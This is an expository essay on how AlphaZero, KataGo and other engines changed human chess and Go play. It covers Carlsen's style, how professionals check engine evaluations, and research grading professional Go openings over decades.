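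Black's queen is now stuck in the corner. Black's king is beside it and a black pawn is in front of it, so it can leave only along the diagonal through g7 and f6. If it moves to g7, White's pawn on h6 takes it, and if it takes the rook on f6, White's queen takes back. Black has no knight left to drive the rook away, and no black pawn can ever attack the rook. A move later, Black's king has no legal moves.

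By the beginner's count, White had 21 points and Black had 25, or only 16 without the trapped queen. White was in no hurry and advanced another pawn to protect the rook, which freed White's queen to move. Black eventually gave up the queen for the rook and resigned after White's 60th move.

A reader can check this explanation by counting the squares the queen can reach. It is harder to explain how a player would know at move 47 that the rook was worth giving up, because that depends on Black having no time to free the queen. But a player who has seen the game might look for the same sacrifice when another queen retreats into a corner, which is more than Go players could do with move 37.

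### Who says they changed their play?

Carlsen gave the clearest testimony, saying at a press conference during the Norway Chess tournament in June 2019, "In essence I have become a very different player in terms of style." He credited both AlphaZero and the grandmaster Daniil Dubov.

Nielsen supports the claim with games. In Norway, Carlsen pushed his rook's pawn to h6 against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov, giving up a pawn to shut Black's bishop into the corner. Nielsen calls Black's position strategically lost, but Mamedyarov drew. Two months earlier, Mamedyarov could have made the same kind of advance against Carlsen but chose a traditional plan. Neither the players nor the commentators mentioned the advance afterwards.

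Later that year Carlsen moved his king to the side of the board with fewer pawns in front of it, against both Levon Aronian and Fabiano Caruana. This looks unsafe by traditional standards, but Sadler and Regan had found that AlphaZero's kings tended to have more free squares around them than those of older engines. In the Aronian game Carlsen's king had four such squares to Aronian's two, but Aronian defended well and drew.

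Carlsen's win against Maxim Matlakov in October 2019 is the best test of whether he had absorbed AlphaZero's ideas or only memorised them. He followed one of AlphaZero's games against Stockfish until Matlakov deviated on move 13, then kept playing in the same style, giving up pawns for the initiative. Nielsen thinks Carlsen had the right plan on move 21 but chose the wrong move, and that Black was objectively fine soon afterwards. Matlakov then went wrong when short of time. Carlsen could still apply the general idea after the memorised moves ran out, but it did not lead him to the best moves.

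Nielsen was on Carlsen's team, and he picked examples that fit his article. Some of the change may also have been a return to the aggressive, sacrificial style Carlsen had as a teenager. Sadler and Regan reprint a game from 2007, ten years before AlphaZero, in which he advanced his rook's pawn and beat Vasily Ivanchuk.

Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, then ranked sixth in the world, told The New Atlantis that players now consider ideas that would once have seemed far-fetched, though he was talking about engines in general. *Winning with an AlphaZero idea in the French at the World Cup* describes a player borrowing a queen move from AlphaZero's 2018 match. Lichess' *Magnus Carlsen plays like AlphaZero* finds AlphaZero's style in a game from 2023, but this is a commentator's impression and doesn't show where Carlsen got the idea.

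### Did more players push the rook's pawn?

Doknjas (2022), in *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)*, calls the pawn advance perhaps the most popular idea to come from neural-network engines, but says it was "not at all new". In the Grünfeld Defence, Black's bishop stands on g7, where it is a good target for the pawn. Doknjas says that one sharp line against this opening rose steeply in popularity from 2019, but he gives no figures.

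No published count seems good enough to test the claim. ChessBase's *How data analysis has changed the NBA and top-level chess* found that only 7 of the 30 most common top-level openings in 1990 were still among the top 30 in 2019. But AlphaZero was around for only the last two of those 29 years, and you can't tell from an opening's name whether anyone pushed a rook's pawn later in the game. A Lichess post with yearly counts for a single opening shows an unusual rook move gaining popularity around 2020. The timing is closer, but the move is a different idea.

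A proper test would compare games from before December 2017 with games from after January 2019, in the same openings and at the same level of play, and count how often the rook's pawn reached the fifth or sixth rank by, say, move 20. Even a clear increase would not separate the influence of AlphaZero's games from that of the engines that followed it.

### Why chess ideas were easier to put into words

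Sadler and Regan did not derive their principles from AlphaZero's internal workings. They admit that nobody can turn its value network into simple rules. DeepMind showed them parts of its search, but these were more numbers. In one position, before searching, AlphaZero gave a central pawn advance a prior probability of 10 per cent, only the fourth highest. After a search of 64 positions, the advance had an expected score of 87 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the move with the highest prior.

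Chess players worked from AlphaZero's games and asked DeepMind to run experiments to test their guesses. For example, Stockfish avoids the Grünfeld with Black, so DeepMind had the engines start games from that opening. This access to DeepMind helped, but it can't fully explain the difference between the chess and Go players, because the Go professionals who wrote commentaries for DeepMind had also seen AlphaGo's assessments.

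Plans in chess are often easier for a reader to check than plans in Go, because many end in something concrete, such as a trapped queen or checkmate. An advantage in Go is often spread across the board, and players have no exact way to measure influence. AlphaZero's opponent, Stockfish, was strong but sometimes misjudged slow attacks, so their games also showed what happens to a player who ignores such attacks. These lessons were harder to see in the 50 games that AlphaGo played against itself, because both sides had the same understanding.

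Chess players also had words for most of what AlphaZero did. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero discovered the twelve most common human openings by itself, and *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) traces how human concepts appeared in its network during training. Sadler and Regan could therefore print human games beside AlphaZero's. Next to "Risky rooks" they put Polgár's win against Laurent Fressinet in 2000, in which her queen reached f6 and paralysed his king and rook. AlphaZero mainly changed how much players valued such an advantage.

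Both Go and chess players have had to trust the engine's evaluations, though to different degrees. Go players relied on them to decide whether the corner was worth more than the wall after an early 3-3 invasion, and chess players rely on them to decide whether lasting activity is worth a pawn.

Players can also read too much into AlphaZero's style. Carlsen once surprised Wesley So with a pawn sacrifice taken from an AlphaZero game in *Game Changer*. Nielsen points out that the engine had been forced to start that game from a position it evaluated poorly, and that the sacrifice was just the best move left. AlphaZero also chose the Berlin Defence, one of the most solid openings, when playing Black. Nielsen says this is simply because the Berlin is good. People who drew lessons from the ten games of 2017 relied on a small sample full of spectacular attacks. DeepMind later tested whether four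 grandmasters could learn ideas taken from AlphaZero's network itself.

### From one private engine to a free one

In 2017 Doggers asked eight grandmasters what they would pay to be the only top player with access to AlphaZero. Sergey Karjakin offered $100,000 on the spot, and Vachier-Lagrave thought it would be worth at least seven figures. Caruana would not have paid an exorbitant sum, because a well-prepared player still has to play good chess, and Adams said he would never remember the moves.

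Chess players couldn't use AlphaZero themselves because DeepMind didn't release it. In 2018, volunteers launched Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same method. It beat Stockfish 53.5–46.5 in the final of a leading computer championship in 2019. Pete notes that Leela, like AlphaZero, often placed a lone pawn near the enemy king, which fans called a "fawn pawn". The two engines learned this separately, so it is less likely to be an accident of AlphaZero's training, though engines that learn in the same way could make the same mistake.

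Stockfish 12, the first official release with a neural network, came out in September 2020 and was roughly 130 rating points stronger than the previous version in games between engines. AlphaZero had been about 52 points stronger than Stockfish 8. Since Stockfish 12 was free and ran on a laptop, any club player could probably use an engine stronger than AlphaZero within three years of AlphaZero's announcement.

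*Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) argues that the release of Stockfish 12 changed preparation more than AlphaZero did. Before it, players still sometimes doubted engines in slow, strategic positions. Afterwards, they could treat the recommended move as best and spend their time trying to understand it. In 3.9 million tournament games, the draw rate rose from about 24 per cent between 2015 and early 2020 to about 28 per cent between late 2021 and 2023. It barely moved when AlphaZero's games and *Game Changer* came out. These results fit the claim about preparation but don't show it directly, because the pandemic interrupted play at almost the same time as Stockfish 12 appeared, most of the players were far below grandmaster level, and the data contain no moves or openings.

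The current Stockfish 18 is even stronger, and every professional can run it, so having the best engine is no longer much of an advantage. Aronian said in 2017 that he was still using a five-year-old program because he would have to play the resulting position himself, so it had to suit a human. Carlsen has long chosen unusual or even slightly inferior moves to take opponents out of their preparation, where a player who has only memorised the engine's moves may not know how to continue. Vachier-Lagrave sees a risk in the preparation itself: "If you're used to looking at computer lines, your brain will not switch on".

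## How do professionals study with an engine, and how do they check what it says?

Vachier-Lagrave's worry that the brain doesn't switch on applies to anyone who reads the engine's answer before thinking about the position. Strong players can avoid this by testing their own ideas on the engine and looking closely when its evaluations surprise them.

### A working session

Suppose a Go professional has just lost a game as Black and loads it into KataGo. The program draws a graph of Black's win rate and estimated score after every move, and the graph falls steeply in a few places. At one of these drops, Black protected a weak group of stones. KataGo's first choice is a large move on the other side of the board, and it estimates that Black's move was 4 points worse.

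A player who stops here has learned the right move for a position that will probably never come up again. KataGo's continuation may not help much either, because White answers the large move nearby and leaves the weak group alone, so it doesn't show the attack Black feared when protecting the group. The player therefore puts KataGo's large move on the board and then plays that attack for White. KataGo may have given the attack only a handful of playouts before, but now every playout starts from the position after it.

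Black's estimate should hardly get worse, because it already allows for the best reply the search found for White. If the estimate holds, KataGo's next few moves show how the group survives, and the player can shift a stone or two to find out when the attack begins to work. If the estimate drops by ten points, the search had missed the attack and Black was right to fear it.

Something like this happened in public in 2023, when Shin Jinseo played Ke Jie in the team event of the Asian Games. Ke had a large group of white stones that needed two eyes, which are separate enclosed spaces, to be safe from capture, because an opponent can't fill both at once. At move 127 Shin connected a stone that Ke was about to capture, which gave Ke more stones to take. But the five lost stones formed a compact shape called a bulky five. After Ke captured them, Shin could play in the middle of the empty space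 they left, which stopped Ke from dividing it into two eyes. Ke resigned once his group was dead.

In his autobiography, quoted at length in Go Magic's *Learning from Pro autobiographies #4*, Shin recalls that even the engine had not predicted the move, and that its graph swung completely towards Black only once the stone was on the board. This is the winner's own account, but anyone can check the line because it ends with a dead group.

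Strong players also compare the engine's lines with positions they already know. A commenter on a page by Karlsson, who is a mid-level amateur dan player, recommends the streams of Michael Redmond, who explores many variations around an engine's suggestion and relates them to similar positions from his own experience. The commenter contrasts him with beginners, who look for drops in the graph and repeat the recommended move.

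### Predicting the number first

Morse told Lantz that he starts with a theory before looking at the engine's answer, for example that playing a position in a certain way will raise his score by half a point. He then plays the moves. If the engine's estimate drops by 3 points instead, he tries to work out why, changes the theory, and tests it again.

The prediction keeps Morse from making up a reason afterwards. He expected half a point and got minus 3, so his theory was off by 3.5 points. If he then predicts the change correctly in several related positions, his new theory explains the moves and would probably have led him to them without KataGo. But he checks his predictions against KataGo's evaluations, so correct predictions show that he understands those evaluations, which may be wrong.

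Morse says that people used to test theories like this by asking stronger players and trusting their answers, and that a Westerner probably had to move to Asia to find enough stronger players. Even Korea has too few 9-dan professionals to meet the demand.

He also says the method goes wrong for some players because they assume the engine is right, or because they look at its answer first and never form a question. He thinks weaker players have become far too confident about which move is correct. When he learned Go, shortly after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, he would guess that a move had been bad and try something else in the next game.

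### Why points taught players more than a win rate

This kind of study works much less well with a win rate alone. KataGo's documentation has a sample position with a win rate of 86.7 per cent and a lead of 8.2 points. For illustration, assume that a smooth curve runs through that position and through 50 per cent for an even one:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{lead}/4.4}}$$

A 2-point mistake in an even game then lowers the win rate from 50 to 39 per cent. The same mistake by a player who is 20 points ahead lowers it from 98.9 to 98.4 per cent, a change too small to notice on a graph. The real curve also gets steeper as the game goes on. In the last few moves of a close game, a one-point mistake can lower the win rate from nearly 100 per cent to nearly 0. So a player who looks only at the win rate will study some trivial errors and miss some large ones.

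Morse says a human occasionally makes a 3-point mistake against an engine but mostly loses gradually, by giving up perhaps 0.2 points at a time, which is too little to call a mistake.

Strong players already judge positions in points. Morse counts each side's territory, which can be 60 points each, and then estimates how much the unsettled parts of the board are worth. He might conclude that Black needs 30 more points from his influence to win, and consider whether that is realistic. If he decides it is, but KataGo's estimate implies that the influence is worth only 22, he knows that he overvalued it by about 8 points. A win rate of 20 per cent would show that Black is behind, but not by how much.

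KataGo also uses its score estimate to choose moves. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 reports in *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) that AlphaGo played safe once it was ahead, while KataGo keeps playing to increase its lead. This makes KataGo's moves in won positions more useful to copy than AlphaGo's.

Chess players don't have a real equivalent, because Stockfish's scores reflect the chance of winning.

### How Shin Jinseo and Kim Chae-young train

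Michelle Kim's MIT Technology Review feature *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (2026) describes how Shin opens KataGo every morning. The program marks its first choice with a blue spot. Shin follows the spots, rearranges the stones, and tries to work out why KataGo chose each move. Before a match he does this for most of his waking hours, and he compares it to an ascetic practice. 羊城晚报 reports that he spends more than ten hours a day with engines.

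Korean fans call Shin "Shintelligence". Michelle Kim cites a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League (baduk is Korean for Go), which found that his moves matched the engine's first choice 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 28.5 per cent for all players. If each player made 100 moves in a game, Shin would match the engine on about nine more of them than the average player.

The match rate is a crude measure of how well somebody plays. Shin differs from the engine on five moves out of eight, but many of these moves presumably lose very little, because a Go position often has several moves of nearly equal value. A player who always played KataGo's second choice and lost a tenth of a point each time would have a match rate of zero. Forced moves, such as saving stones from immediate capture, raise everyone's rate. The rate also depends on which version of the engine the study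 used and how long the engine searched, and KataGo has become stronger since 2022.

A match rate doesn't show why a player chose a move either. Many players told Michelle Kim that the first 50 moves of a game are often identical to the engine's suggestions, but this can't be literally true of the average game. Each player makes 25 of those 50 moves. If all 25 matched, an average player who makes 100 moves and matches the engine on 28.5 per cent of them would match only three or four times in the other 75, fewer than forced moves alone should produce. The players probably mean that KataGo approves of their opening moves, whether or not they are its first choice.

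Some of Shin's lead over the average may come from memory. In Matovic's forum thread about the feature (2026), the user Uri Blass argues that top players probably remember more opening moves than weaker ones for the same amount of training. Mok Jin-seok, a former head coach of the Korean national team, has a different explanation. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo* quotes him as saying that today's players must accept AI and make it their own, and that Shin absorbs its moves better than other professionals. Shin's own comment is consistent with both explanations. According to Live in the Future's 2026 blog post *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*, he thinks KataGo played a massive part in his rise to number one, although everyone else was studying with it too.

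Kim Chae-young, one of the best female players, had to start again when engines changed the game, because much of her intuition turned out to be wrong. She told Michelle Kim that learning from an engine is less about reasoning through each move than about developing a gut feeling. She may still have absorbed the moves if that feeling carries over to positions she has never studied. Nobody has tested whether it does, and she can't easily check the feeling because she can't inspect the steps that led to it.

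She has also used the engine to check the games of top male players, who used to seem invincible to her, and she now knows that they make mistakes. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, says that women had little access to the male circles where the strongest players trained, and that engines have made training conditions much better for them. An engine can make up for a lack of strong training partners even if it never explains a move. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin.

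### Answer key or principles?

Lee Sedol told Michelle Kim that he had learned Go as an art, and that it stops being art "if you copy your moves from an answer key". Morse also dislikes this way of studying, and calls the idea that Go has an answer sheet the most toxic way to view the game. But he doesn't think the best players study this way now.

According to Morse, engines taught professionals that they can leave almost any joseki (a standard corner sequence) partway through if something elsewhere on the board is more urgent. A player who understands this can start joseki in several corners and see how the opponent answers in one before deciding how to finish another. The opponent's replies can each be standard and still work badly together. A player who knows only complete sequences can't play this way, so Morse thinks the principles of engine openings now matter more than exact moves.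 Players still have to learn some joseki move by move, such as the complicated flying knife. He believes there were more of these before engines, when anyone who wanted to play the Large Avalanche against a professional had to know all of it.

Nam is less optimistic. She says top players can imitate engine moves but have not yet deduced the general principles behind them. The two views differ less than they seem to. "You may leave a joseki early" is a principle, and it opens up moves that earlier professionals would not have considered. But players still have to judge when to leave by comparing the value of two unfinished areas, and humans are much worse at this than KataGo. Morse also admits he doesn't know very well how top professionals work with engines.

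Shin's book partly supports Morse. Shin warns that players who only follow the blue spots will limit their study, and he tries to imagine moves beyond the recommendations. According to Go Magic, he rarely plays full games against an engine because its rhythm is so unlike a human opponent's. He also reminds readers that a win rate is only a probability, as he has both won and lost games after the estimate for one side fell to 5 per cent.

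Lee seems to object to copying rather than to engines. Jang Min-gwon (2026) reports in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* that Lee described the difference between Shin's strength and his own as that between heaven and earth. Lee also said Go had shown that people improve faster the more they understand AI and learn from it.

Morse recalls that when Shin commented on his own world championship games for the Korean channel Baduk TV, he would occasionally show KataGo's recommendation, call it one of KataGo's errors, and give the move he considered correct. Shin is better placed to do this than any other human, but his judgment alone doesn't establish whether he or KataGo is right.

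### What a player can check without understanding the move

The easiest way to check an engine's estimate, as in the working session, is to play the most dangerous reply and see whether the estimate holds. This exposes tactical oversights very well, because the line ends in a definite result, such as a captured group. In a quiet position, each reply only leads to another position to evaluate, so the player again has to trust the value network.

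A player can also check a move by letting the engine search for longer. In July 2026 Shin played three handicap games against KataGo, which had 20 seconds for each move. Morse says that people who ran KataGo at home with far more playouts got some different moves in the second game. The engine's first choice after a short search may therefore change, and a player can trust it more if it is still the first choice after a search a hundred times as long. But the same network scores the positions in both searches, so a longer search may not correct a mistake that the network makes about a whole type of position.

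Players testing their own candidate move need to give it a fair search, because the engine may have spent only one or two playouts on it. They can play the candidate on the board and search from there, then do the same with KataGo's move, so that the two estimates are based on similar amounts of search.

A second engine helps if it is likely to make different mistakes. In chess, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero were developed quite differently, and Stockfish examines far more positions, so their agreement is useful evidence. Most strong Go engines learned from self-play in much the same way and may make the same mistakes. Agreement between two versions of KataGo is even weaker evidence, but disagreement between them is more informative. Morse says that KataGo's community collects positions the engine gets wrong, usually complicated ones about whether a group lives or dies, and trains it on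 them. If a professional objects to a recommended move and a newer version no longer recommends it, the professional was probably right.

Real games are a weak test of an engine's recommendation. Suppose a new opening move raises a player's chance of winning from 50 to 52 per cent. The random error in a player's share of wins over n games is about 0.5 divided by the square root of n, so the improvement is twice the size of the error only after 2,500 games, or 25 years at 100 games a year. Researchers can pool the games of many professionals, but those who adopt a new move first may also be the best prepared, and opponents soon learn how to answer it. Players can learn from results fairly quickly that a move is disastrous, but not whether a recommendation is worth half a point.

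### What a winning record says about one move

For most engine moves, a player's main evidence is that the engine wins, even when the human has an advantage. Lee told Kim Hyun-dong, in *Can't stop AI in Go*, that he had lost to engines even with a two-stone handicap, and had barely won when he had unlimited time and the engine had 20 seconds. Morse says that FineArt, an engine that professionals can challenge online, gives them two stones and wins about 90 per cent of the games, when each player has only a minute per move.

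These results show that the engine is far stronger overall than its opponents, but it could still make many bad moves. An engine that usually wins after giving a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, could make five 3-point mistakes in an even game and still be the favourite. AlphaGo won 60 online games as Master. If it made about 100 moves in each and 2 per cent of them were mistakes, it made 120 mistakes and lost none of those games, because its opponents made more or worse ones. AlphaGo also had an excellent record when it made its mistake at move 79 against Lee.

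An engine's record of wins shows that its moves are good on average, which is only indirect evidence for a particular move. To judge that move better, a player needs to know how often the engine errs in similar positions, and wins and losses don't measure that. Professionals also look hardest at the recommendations that seem wrong to them, and mistakes may be more common among those than among the engine's moves in general.

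### Who is right when a professional disagrees?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, gives a general rule for these disagreements in Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*. He calls an agent efficient relative to you in some domain if you can't think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it chose. If you think you see a better move than an efficient engine's, the rule is to conclude that your move has a flaw or that the engine's move is better than it looks.

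Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares chess programs from 1985 and 2015. A decent amateur might notice that the 1985 program moved its queen too often. The same amateur can't detect any such habit in the 2015 program, and can explain its moves only by saying that they probably lead to a win. If Anyone Builds It's *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* describes the same attitude towards Magnus Carlsen, whose bad-looking moves make you check the board for what you missed.

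Morse once studied a game that KataGo had played against itself. He thought one side had overlooked a clever tactical move, about 50 moves later, that would make it lose by 2 points. The person who had run the game still had KataGo's figures, which showed that it had found the tactic long before. According to Morse, KataGo chose that line because it was the most complicated way to try to avoid losing by a point.

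The words "relative to you" matter, though. Arbital makes an exception for a grandmaster with hours to think, and says that not every apparent mistake by a chess program of the time was secretly clever. Engines have improved since then, so the exception has presumably shrunk. An engine also evaluates a move by how the game would go against a copy of itself, so a professional may fully agree with the evaluation and still have good reason to play a simpler move against a human opponent who is short of time.

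When the disagreement is really about which move is stronger, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the professional is right:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{disagrees}) = \frac{e\,h}{e\,h + (1-e)\,f}$$

Here e is the share of positions in which the professional's candidate is really better than the engine's. The professional prefers their own candidate with probability h when it is better and with probability f when it is worse. The calculation leaves out positions where the two moves are about equally good.

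The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the professional's candidate is better in 20 of 1,000 positions, so e is 2 per cent. The professional recognises 80 per cent of these, which gives 16 justified objections, and misjudges 20 per cent of the other 980, which gives 196 unjustified ones. The professional is therefore right in 16 of 212 disagreements, or about 8 per cent, despite judging 80 per cent of all positions correctly.

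| Illustrative case | e | h | f | Chance that the human is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, ordinary position | 2% | 80% | 20% | 8% |
| Player who can't tell which move is better | 2% | 50% | 50% | 2% |
| Professional who would spot every engine mistake | 2% | 100% | 20% | 9% |
| Position of a type that the engine often misjudges | 20% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Professional who objects only after finding a concrete refutation | 2% | 80% | 1% | 62% |

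Engines make so few mistakes that getting better at spotting them hardly helps a professional. It helps far more to reduce false alarms, or objections to good moves, which a professional can do by playing out the engine's answer to each objection and dropping the objection if the answer works.

A longer search can also shift the odds that the professional is right. Suppose the engine, given more time, switches to the professional's move in 70 per cent of cases where the professional is right and 10 per cent where the professional is wrong. The chance that the professional is right then rises from 8 to 36 per cent if the engine switches, and falls to about 3 per cent if it doesn't. A second engine shifts the odds in the same way, but only to the extent that its mistakes are independent of the first engine's.

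The table doesn't show how often Shin was right on Baduk TV, because nobody has published a count of his objections or of how many proved correct. He may well belong in the last row, since he knows KataGo's habits and probably tried his own moves on it before going on air. A club player who objects to every strange-looking move belongs in the second row.

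## Did human play improve, and was it memory or understanding?

Professional Go players began to play better openings within two years of AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, at least according to the engines researchers used to grade their games. It is much harder to tell whether the players understood the new moves, because a good move gets the same grade whether the player memorised it or knows why it is good.

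### Grading 71 years of openings

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) covers professional games from 1950 to 2021. Its first author is the marketing researcher Minkyu Shin, not the player Shin Jinseo. The team used KataGo to grade about 5.8 million moves, all of them from the first 60 moves of a game. KataGo simulated 10,000 game patterns for each move, or 58 billion in total, to find the move it would have played and to estimate the win rate after each of the two moves. The human move's score, called its decision quality, is:

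$$\text{decision quality} = 100 - (\text{win rate after the engine's move} - \text{win rate after the human's move})$$

If the engine's move leads to a win rate of 52 per cent and the human's move leads to 47.5 per cent, the human's move loses 4.5 percentage points and scores 95.5. A move that matches the engine's choice scores 100.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) had tested nearly the same measure on a known case of cheating. In September 2020 a 13-year-old professional secretly used an engine in an online tournament game, and confessed two months later. She lost an average of 1.02 percentage points a move over her first 50 moves, compared with 2.35 in her 51 other professional games, so the measure does detect engine-like play.

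By this measure, professional openings hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, but then the scores rose steeply. For most moves the average gain was about 0.6 percentage points, after adjusting for the player and the move number. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so by KataGo's estimate a typical professional from after the change would come out of the opening about 18 percentage points better off against one from before it. Two players who had both improved would not gain this advantage over each other.

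Shin and colleagues link the improvement to novelty. In each game they found the first move that produced a sequence nobody in their database had played before, and subtracted its number from 60 to get a novelty index. A game whose first new move is move 10 has an index of 50. The index normally drifts down over the years, because the database grows and players have to get further into a game before the sequence is new, but it jumped after 2016.

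The first new move in each game also improved more than the other moves. It used to score 0.61 percentage points below familiar moves, and later only 0.09 below. Because familiar moves improved too, the new move's own quality rose by about 1.11 points. But each game has only one first new move among its 60 moves. If the other 59 each improved by 0.60 points, the new move accounts for about 3 per cent of the total improvement (1.11 of 36.5 points). It might also have helped indirectly, by leading to positions that suited the players better, but Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the gain.

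### What the improvement was worth

A second team graded moves from fewer years with a different engine and got a similar result. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) used Leela Zero, at five seconds a move, to analyse 750,990 moves, the first 30 from each of 25,033 games that 1,242 professionals played between 2015 and 2019. A revised version, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023), which the *Strategic Management Journal* published in 2025, leaves out 60 of the games and has the same main result.

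Before the original Leela came out in February 2017, the average professional move was 2.47 percentage points worse than the engine's choice. Afterwards the gap was 0.756 points smaller, an improvement of about 30 per cent. The improvement was roughly 0.2 points in the first full quarter after Leela's release and grew by about 0.12 points a quarter. Players also made a third fewer serious errors, meaning moves that lose at least ten percentage points. Such errors were already rare in openings, so this meant about one fewer per player every 18 games.

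By Leela Zero's estimates, an improvement of 0.756 percentage points on each of a player's 15 moves in the first 30 adds up to about 11 percentage points of win rate. The effect on actual results was much smaller. In the revised paper, players whose opening moves were on average one percentage point better won 2.6 percentage points more often. At that rate, the whole improvement would be worth about 2 extra wins in 100 games against an opponent who had not improved. After the opening, two humans still have some 200 moves in which to lose a small lead.

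### Who improved?

Choi and colleagues split the professionals at the median age, about 27, and found that the younger half improved by 0.20 to 0.27 percentage points a move more than the older half, depending on which other factors the researchers adjusted for. The gap between the two groups had not been widening before 2017. The researchers think younger players are less suspicious of a program's advice and more used to new technology.

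The younger half also won more of its games against the older half after Leela's release, 58.5 per cent compared with 53.1 before. Some of this increase would probably have happened anyway, because over five years young players gain experience and older ones slow down. Adjusting for ranking and individual players reduces the gain to 2.4 percentage points, and adjusting for opening quality as well reduces it to 1.8. So about three quarters of the 2.4-point gain came from something other than the average quality of the younger players' first 15 moves, perhaps better play later in the game.

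In the 2021 version, Chinese and Korean professionals also improved more than Japanese ones, by 0.23 to 0.32 percentage points a move. AlphaGo had played no public match in Japan, and people there searched for it online far less. An expert the researchers interviewed said that the Japanese regard Go as an art form, which may have slowed the adoption of engines.

Professionals of every strength improved, the weakest fifth by up to 49 per cent and the top tenth by up to 45 per cent. In the same team's later study of opening patterns, the strongest players changed their openings most. These findings can both be true because a weaker professional can gain a lot just by avoiding a few bad moves, without playing a fashionable sequence to the end.

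Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, found that early chess computers helped players by standing in for scarce human training partners. According to Choi and colleagues, only players weaker than the machines benefited. The Go program Crazy Stone, which was far below professional strength when a version came out in 2015, had no measurable effect on professional openings, presumably because professionals needed an engine that could correct them.

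Neither team reports separate results for men and women, although Choi and colleagues collected data on players' sex for the 2021 version. Nam Chi-hyung's view that engines have greatly improved training conditions for women may well be right, but these figures can't confirm it.

### Did it help to see the engine's lines?

By the middle of 2017, professionals had more than a hundred of AlphaGo's games to study. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) argue in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* that these games taught professionals very little. They used Leela Zero to grade 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. The gap between the human moves and the engine's barely changed in the year and a half after Lee's defeat. It began to fall clearly only after 25 October 2017, when Leela Zero came out.

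Some researchers conclude that players learn from an engine's "reasoning processes" rather than from its moves alone. They use that term for the engine's list of candidate moves, with their win rates and likely continuations. This information doesn't amount to a principle.

The other team's figures fit this timing fairly well. In the first three quarters after the original Leela, younger players' extra gain was between 0.07 and 0.20 percentage points per move. From the fourth quarter, which began two months after Leela Zero's release, it was between 0.21 and 0.35. But professionals may have needed several months to absorb the AlphaGo games that DeepMind published in early 2017, which would have improved their results at about the same time.

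Korean men must serve in the military for 18 to 24 months, usually without a powerful computer or much time for Go, so professionals who are serving provide a rough comparison group. Shin, Kim and Kim found that these players showed no clear improvement after Leela Zero's release, while other professionals did. This is good evidence that the improvement did not happen to everybody. It is weaker evidence that studying engine lines caused it, because the soldiers missed most other kinds of training too. They also played at most about one tournament game a month, so even a real improvement would have been hard to detect.

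The essayist Henrik Karlsson accepts the timing but doubts the explanation. He looked at online forums about Lizzie, a program that displays Leela Zero's analysis, and got the impression that users pay little attention to the move sequences it shows and mostly look for sudden drops in the win rate. He suggests that a free engine helped by letting players see a great many examples of good play. On this view, explanations may even have held people back, because humans prefer moves that follow a simple rule and the engine does not choose moves that way.

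The commenter who recommended Redmond's streams replied that top players study differently, and that the two explanations are compatible. A player who tries one refutation after another, as in the working session described earlier, also sees dozens of examples that train intuition. This seems right, and because Leela Zero gave players both the lines and many examples on the same day, its release date can't separate the two explanations. Researchers could separate them by showing some players only the engine's moves and others the lines too, then testing both groups on new positions.

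### The tests against memorisation

Players who question an engine at home might still only be memorising its answers. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in five ways.

| What they examined | What they found after engines arrived |
|---|---|
| Moves that differ from KataGo's first choice, about 60 per cent of the total | Quality still rose |
| Moves 21 to 60, by which point 99 per cent of games have left the database | Quality still rose, up to about move 50 |
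| Replies to an opponent who has just left KataGo's preferred sequence | Quality still rose |
| First new moves that differ from KataGo's choice | They still came earlier in the game |
| The novelty index after adding 600,000 simulated KataGo moves to the older games | It still rose |

They conclude only that memorisation can't be the whole explanation, but some readers have taken more from the paper. Karlsson writes that memorisable moves account for 40 per cent of the improvement and "human moves" for 60. In the paper, 40 per cent is the share of all moves that match KataGo's choice, and 60 per cent is the share that differ from it. Nobody has split the improvement itself that way. Karlsson also wrote at first that the weakest professionals had overtaken the strongest professionals from before AlphaGo, but he corrected this when a reader pointed out that the graph shows only the average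 player.

Memorisation alone could produce the result of the first test, although that test looks like the strongest because a move that differs from the engine's can't be a copy of it. Suppose a player faces ten typical opening positions and matches the engine in four. The player's usual move loses 5 percentage points in each of two others and 1 point in each of the remaining four, so the six moves that differ from the engine's have an average quality of 97.7. If the player then memorises the engine's moves for the two positions with the larger losses, only four differing moves remain, and their average quality is 99. The average rises by 1.3 points although the player handles those four positions exactly as before.

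Players seem to study their biggest mistakes first, if Karlsson's impression of the forums is right. So at least part of the rise in the first test probably comes from the resulting change in which moves remain. Shin and colleagues could check this by following the same type of position over time.

The third test has a different weakness. Players match KataGo on about 40 per cent of their moves. If that rate holds at the start of the game, the chance that the first three moves all match is 6 per cent, so the first departure nearly always comes while the board is almost empty. In Shin and colleagues' example, Black departs from the engine's sequence on the third move of the game, and they grade White's reply. Every professional has seen thousands of positions with three stones on the board, so White may be replying from memory.

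### Memorising corner by corner

In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, a competitive Go player who blogs as tuesdaybornwhale, objects more generally that the tests borrow their idea of novelty from chess, where the whole board matters from the start and players memorise whole positions. Once a chess player makes a new move, the opponent may really face an unfamiliar position.

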